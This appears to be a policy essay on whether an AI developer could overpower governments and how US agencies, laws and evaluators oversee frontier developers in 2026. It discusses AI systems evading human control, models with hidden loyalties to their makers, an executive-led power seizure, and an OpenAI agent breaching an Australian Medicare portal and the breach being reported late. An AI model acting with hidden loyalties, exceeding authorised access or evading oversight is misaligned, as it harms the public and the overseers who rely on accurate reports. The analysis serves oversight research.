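Agencies could also watch for signs that a foreign army would never give, such as a developer that stops selling its best models or produces much more with fewer staff. Both can have innocent explanations, since a company may withhold a model for safety reasons or become more efficient. A defence ministry's growing dependence on a developer is easier to measure. If the ministry is willing to look, it can find out from its own records, without spying on anyone, which operations would stop if a supplier withdrew.

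### Would governments let it happen?

The blog post *AI Researchers Don't Understand the State* argues that people who think about AI for a living tend to treat companies as the main actors and governments as background. In its account, a company that won the AI race would have to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, which would mean controlling every government on Earth. The post asks why anyone expects governments to allow this.

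*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from March 2025, argues that existing laws on military technology would give American officials enough power to resist a private developer. They could start informally by sending a couple of people to each developer and asking to follow its progress. The writer, who admits to being no expert in law or government, thinks a developer could escape a government determined to take control only through a very rapid advance.

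Foreign governments might also intervene. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival state's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Their argument is about states, but a government that feared American dominance would have little reason to spare an American company.

The events of 2026 support part of this objection. American officials twice moved quickly to restrict Anthropic's products. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* describes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as part of an inevitable conflict between companies and nation-states, which must keep their monopoly on force.

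This makes an open challenge to the state look close to hopeless, at least while the state's forces work. It applies much less to Kastner's story, in which the company never fights the government because the government adopts its systems. Informal visits would not help much either if the visitors could not tell whether a company's answers were true. As AI takes over more of the research, visitors will also find fewer employees who could contradict the chief executive. Pressure could even bring a crisis forward, because Kastner's executive acts when he expects to lose control of his company, much as Prigozhin did.

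Heads of government may be the more likely usurpers. Davidson said in the AXRP interview that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have been worse at stopping elected leaders from removing the checks on their own power, as in Hungary and Venezuela. A president already commands the armed forces and has a lawful reason to want their AI systems to obey him. *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* describes five exercises, organised by Barton Gellman of the Brennan Center for Justice, in which 175 people, including former officials of both parties, rehearsed for an authoritarian US president.

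This objection is probably right about which danger is greater today. Automated research could narrow the gap, because a chief executive can replace researchers without asking anyone outside the company, whereas a president who wants to replace soldiers needs money from Congress and cooperation from the armed forces. The two dangers also overlap, since a president would need a developer to supply the systems and a developer would be safer with a president's support. Security agencies that report to the president would be least useful against an alliance between them.

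### How large could a lead become?

Competition may prevent any developer from gaining a decisive advantage. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's rivals trail it by three to nine months. By the start of 2026 the race looked closer, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two American rivals only one month behind the leader. Even in that scenario, the government sends military and intelligence staff into the companies to protect them from foreign theft. Congress does not order developers to hand over their models for national security testing until AI has caused deaths and protests.

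Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could also narrow a lead. In the second half of the European exercise, an open-weight model as capable as FlowGPT appeared. That ended the national champion's advantage but left officials with no company to pressure. Open models limit a leading developer's power only if they keep up with the models it uses privately.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees that the top companies have been within a few months of one another, but argues that a few months could become a huge gap once AI greatly speeds up AI research. The size of the gap would depend on how much of the research AI can do.

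If AI does a share *a* of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. In Stix and colleagues' calculation, efficiency normally triples each year, so a three-month lead gives a developer an efficiency advantage of a factor of 3<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.3. At *s* times the normal speed, the same lead gives a factor of 3<sup>*s*/4</sup>.

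| Share of research that AI does | Speed of research | Value of a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal | 1.3 times the efficiency |
| 50 per cent | 2 times normal | 1.7 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times normal | About 16 times |

Automating half the work would hardly change the balance between companies, but automating nearly all of it might. Even the last row describes only efficiency, and nobody knows how large an efficiency gain would be enough to overpower a government. The calculation also ignores the time and computing power that experiments need, which would probably slow progress.

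AI developers have already automated some of their work. In 2025 Stix and colleagues reported that Google had used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Writing code is only part of research, so AI's share of Google's research may have been much smaller. They also cited evidence that AI systems were increasingly able to complete long, complex AI research tasks faster than people.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* finds real evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but concludes that its effect on the pace of AI is less clear. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects very rapid progress, but he also acknowledges in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI may not advance "anywhere near as fast as I imagine".

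If progress is slow, a sudden seizure of power becomes much less likely, and officials will have more time to notice what a company can do. They may also have more time to become dependent on it. AT&T had hardly any competitors, so it made itself indispensable to America's nuclear forces without having to race ahead of them.

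## How governments watch AI developers now, and proposals to change it

By December 2026 the American intelligence chief was coordinating AI policy, the Commerce Department was reviewing new models, and outside evaluators had begun working inside two leading developers. They mostly look at what AI models might do and who might steal them. It is much less clear who is responsible for asking whether a developer could overpower the government.

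### What agencies publish about AI

The Annual Threat Assessment is the best public guide to what American intelligence agencies worry about. In the 2025 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community warned of "a diverse set of foreign actors". One part covers criminals and terrorists, and the other covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The main discussion of AI is in the China chapter, where analysts judged that China almost certainly has a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Companies appear in that chapter as victims from which China has stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property.

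The analysts understood that a supplier can gain power over a state, warning that China could restrict exports of critical minerals and that its position in medicines could give it leverage in a dispute. The same reasoning would apply to an American company on which the Pentagon depended, but their document has one part on criminals and another on hostile states, with no obvious place for such a company. The analysts also thought that Xi Jinping's "blending of domestic and foreign security threats" was harming China's standing abroad, so they may avoid assessing American companies on principle as well as out of habit.

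The 2026 edition of the U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment has a separate section on technology, which Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees as a shift towards treating technological rivalry as a contest between countries. The edition's AI chapter does not mention American developers, but this is weak evidence about what the agencies privately believe, because they focused on threats during the next year and offered policymakers more in classified briefings.

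In his annual speech on threats in October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said his service was looking at future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. This danger has no foreign enemy behind it, but McCallum was talking about the systems rather than their owners. Germany's domestic intelligence service has for years included Scientology in its annual report, so it is willing to name a private organisation that has no army and has attacked nobody. But ordinary companies appear in that report mainly as targets of espionage and sabotage.

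### A spy chief in charge of AI policy

In 2025 the Trump administration saw AI as a race with China that America would win by leaving companies alone, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials:

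- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a competition and consumer regulator
- Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk

Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the Super Intelligence Force (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its stated purpose is to keep America ahead and protect Americans' interests (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

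The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, but did commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic could include what a developer does with its own models, if the advisers read it that way.

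Clayton has a wide remit for an intelligence chief. He now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). He has also been acting national cyber director since late November, while the Senate considers Trump's nominee (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

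There are good arguments for this arrangement. Before the attacks of September 2001, no one had the power to draw on information from every agency, and Clayton comes closer to having it. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he also knows how to regulate companies by requiring disclosure. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, found that he had received mostly favorable reviews in Washington.

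But the law requires Clayton's office to produce a threat assessment every year, and in the next one it may have to judge the results of his own AI policy. An intelligence chief who is responsible for keeping American developers ahead has a reason not to describe one of them as a danger. His new role also weakens the protection that the divide between foreign and domestic intelligence gives Americans. Executive Order 12333 lets intelligence agencies collect information about Americans who consent, and companies that want to please the head of AI policy may consent to extensive collection.

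Michael has a similar conflict of interest. He is building the system through which developers will tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. The task force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". Anthropic would be reporting its failures to a task force whose vice chair called it a security risk, while still fighting that designation in court. Other developers might also hesitate to report problems voluntarily.

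### Testing models and protecting them from China

The Commerce Department manages the government's reviews of new models. Developers take part voluntarily, and reviewers have examined top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The Miami Herald reported in June that the administration would ask developers to submit their most capable models for cybersecurity tests before release. Officials disagree about how much further to go. Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Michael and the investor David Sacks worry about slowing development or reducing competition.

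Security agencies have a clearer role in protecting developers. In a national security memorandum signed on 5 June, Trump told agencies to guard the most advanced models, and the data centres that run them, against foreign adversaries (Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026)). He also told the FBI, Clayton's office and the national cyber director's office to maintain "deep, proactive" partnerships with the industry, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

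This is sensible counter-intelligence, since a stolen model could help China as much as a stolen weapon design. It could also bring agents into regular contact with people who would notice if a chief executive were plotting something. But an agent sent to protect a company will usually deal with its security staff and leaders, and will need their goodwill to do his job. His agency could therefore be the least inclined to suspect the company, despite knowing it best.

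In September the heads of six companies also signed an accord promising the president stronger internal security, independent safety evaluations and oversight by their boards. Trump calls it "morally binding". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the companies to set up a body to regulate themselves. Nguyen thinks they would probably measure whether AI can develop itself, how capable it is in dangerous fields such as cyber attacks and biology, and how well people can control it.

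These measures would miss some of the relevant risk, because a model that obeys its developer perfectly would score well on control and would also suit an executive planning to seize power. Nguyen proposes adding outside members, such as public-interest groups and government laboratories, because nobody would trust six companies to define safety on their own.

### What the government learns from the companies

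Three episodes in 2026 show how much the state relies on developers to tell it what they have.

In April Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking to release generally. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though its advantage in finding them was unclear. Restricting access was probably the responsible choice, since defenders needed time to prepare, but it meant that a private company decided who would get early protection against a new kind of cyber attack.

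Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Wiles helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Pentagon was then still trying to remove the company's products. Officials could argue about this only because Anthropic had announced Mythos.

In June an AI agent made by OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia's security agencies would at least have had a known enemy to look for if a foreign intelligence service had broken in, but in this case they depended on a foreign company to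 report a break-in by its own product, which it did about three months late.

The third episode concerns how much outsiders can learn when a developer cooperates. Anthropic had reported that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human wishes was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

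Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Similarly, of the two reviews of COINTELPRO, the harsher came from the investigators who read the original files. A government that reads only what a developer publishes will therefore probably be somewhat too reassured. The main reason for METR's agreement will also disappear as models improve.

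### Proposals and what they would repair

| Proposal | Step it would mainly help | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Judging models, and authority to block them | Officials block a model made by a critic |
| MONITOR Act | Judging models, and authority to refuse their release | Officials delay approval for companies they dislike |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Noticing through evaluators, and authority to slow development | Officials slow one developer to help another |
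| Evaluators inside companies | Noticing | Evaluators leak trade secrets or watch employees' politics |
| Whistleblower protection | Noticing | Rivals or aggrieved employees make false accusations |
| Several suppliers | Acting | Officials drop suppliers that disagree with them in public |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Judging | Officials treat a model's safety limits as disloyalty |
| Nationalisation | Authority and acting | A president uses the systems for himself |

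As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A permanent office of this kind would provide technical knowledge that was repeatedly missing in the historical cases. In 1938, for example, nobody in Washington knew enough to judge what Standard Oil was giving IG Farben.

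Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, leaving much to the regulator's judgment. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. This requirement would help if the danger came from customers, but a developer that planned to use its best model secretly would have no reason to seek approval.

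The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would regulate more of what happens before release. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability would cover an incident like the Medicare breach, but not an executive who used a model as he intended.

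Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, they would be about five times as efficient by then (3<sup>1.5</sup> = 5.2). If efficiency instead grows ninefold each year, the rate Stix and colleagues imagined for a developer using its own AI, they would be 27 times as efficient (9<sup>1.5</sup> = 27). The delay is a serious weakness in a law meant to address a fast-growing lead, though it may be unavoidable for a new regulator.

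#### Evaluators inside companies

Some developers already give outside evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access much like its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, which may publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

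Anthropic compared its METR evaluators to bank examiners who work permanently inside a bank. The comparison is apt, but it also suggests a risk that evaluators will defer to the company. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to study its bank supervision, and he found that examiners deferred too much to the banks. One person told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within their first three weeks on the job. Regulators can reduce this problem by moving examiners between companies, but that is harder when only a few people understand the technology.

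A voluntary arrangement also protects least against the most dangerous company, because that company can refuse to take part or limit what evaluators see. A law could require access to a developer's most capable internal models and to records of who gives them instructions. Those records would be especially useful against a small group of executives who had replaced most of their staff with AI.

#### Whistleblowers

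As Smedley Butler's testimony illustrates, the person a plot tries to recruit may be the first who can expose it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives some whistleblower protection to AI developers' employees whose work includes managing the risk of serious safety incidents. It also requires developers to report such incidents to the state's emergency services office.

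The California law covers accidents better than coups. Its definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model that escapes its developer's control or carries out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight. A model that helped its developer's chief executive disable a government network might do neither. An engineer outside the safety team might also not qualify for whistleblower protection. Congress could fix both problems fairly easily, without giving any agency new surveillance powers.

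False accusations would do harm, but an official can check each one quietly before anyone acts on it. A bigger problem is getting someone to take a true accusation seriously, as Butler found with J. Edgar Hoover.

#### Several suppliers

The June memorandum gave agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. Of all the proposals, this one probably has the most historical support. The Pentagon could replace Claude in 2026, but it could not replace AT&T in 1953 or SpaceX in 2025. Having several suppliers would also limit the damage if one company's models contained a hidden loyalty.

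Contracts with several AI developers offer less protection than they seem to if all the models run in the same company's data centres, or if one model is much better than the rest. Officials would have to practise switching models, since a replacement nobody has installed is of little use in a crisis. Wagner's mutiny suggests they should practise before announcing any change.

The same memorandum lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy aims, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. One of those aims is to keep ideological bias out of AI, which an administration could interpret to suit itself. A government with several suppliers can punish one for criticising it and still buy from the others, who will notice the punishment.

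#### Audits for hidden loyalties

Auditors could test whether a model secretly favours someone at the company that made it. With present methods, though, a clean result might mean little. Suppose that 2 per cent of models have a hidden loyalty, and that an audit catches 60 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest models. A model that passes still has a 0.9 per cent chance of being disloyal:

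(0.02 × 0.4)/(0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.009.

If the audit flags a model, the chance that it is disloyal is only about 20 per cent:

(0.02 × 0.6)/(0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they suggest that officials should treat a flagged model as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Auditors would learn more if they could also inspect the training data and see who had changed it, because a plotter would then have to get the model past the tests and also deceive the people keeping the records.

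An audit would have to check for loyalty to the president as well as to a company's chief executive. Otherwise officials might approve a model that obeyed one politician and reject one that refused unlawful orders. The Pentagon has already argued in court that Anthropic might train its own moral views into a future Claude, so the difference between a safety limit and a hidden loyalty is likely to be disputed.

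#### Nationalisation

The government could also own part or all of a developer. It has recently taken stakes in other industries. In June 2025 the Trump administration obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad. That August it agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat or any special right to information. A stake like the one in Intel would not help officials notice a threat. A golden share in an AI developer could help if it came with a right to inspect internal models.

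Full nationalisation would need congressional approval in most circumstances. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. Congress would also have to pay the owners, and many researchers might leave rather than work for the government.

State ownership would remove some kinds of dependence, because the developer could no longer sell its services to the government on its own terms, but the developer's power would still exist. When the Crown took over the East India Company's armies in 1858, Indians gained no more control over them. If the government owned the leading AI developer, a president could order it to build systems loyal to him without a chief executive's agreement. The government could also take over a company too late, as in Alex Kastner's scenario.

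### Intelligence agencies or civilian regulators

The first argument for keeping intelligence agencies out is their record of watching dissenters when presidents wanted information. More recently, when Trump gave Bill Pulte the intelligence post before Clayton, Democrats worried that officials might use sensitive intelligence against the president's rivals, according to WNYC's *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*. A regulator usually has to give reasons that a company can challenge in court, but a company may never learn of a secret assessment against it. Engineers may also speak more freely to a safety inspector than to an intelligence officer.

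Those who want the agencies involved can reply that few civilian officials know how to attack a well-defended network, so most may not recognise a model that does it unusually well. Nguyen points out that national security officials would want to know whether a model can produce classified insights. A tester without a security clearance couldn't check that. The NSA also has long experience of opponents who try to hide what they can do.

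Intelligence agencies' skill seems to me a better reason to involve them than their access. The law limits what they may collect at home, so a regulator with a legal right to inspect a developer's internal models could see more than the NSA. The agencies could also contribute their skill without being in charge. Nguyen suggests using a national laboratory such as Sandia as a link between security officials and the companies' own standards body. The NSA could also lend experts to a regulator, much as it may already lend them to the FBI, under rules that bar them from taking what they learn back to the NSA.

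Although the second AT&T case took more than nine years, civilian officials can move quickly when they have the power. The Commerce Department did so in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. But all three bills propose a regulator within Commerce, which also answers to the president, so the regulator could ignore a developer that was useful to him as easily as an intelligence agency could. Congress could guard against this by requiring the regulator to send its findings to the relevant committees and the White House at the same time.
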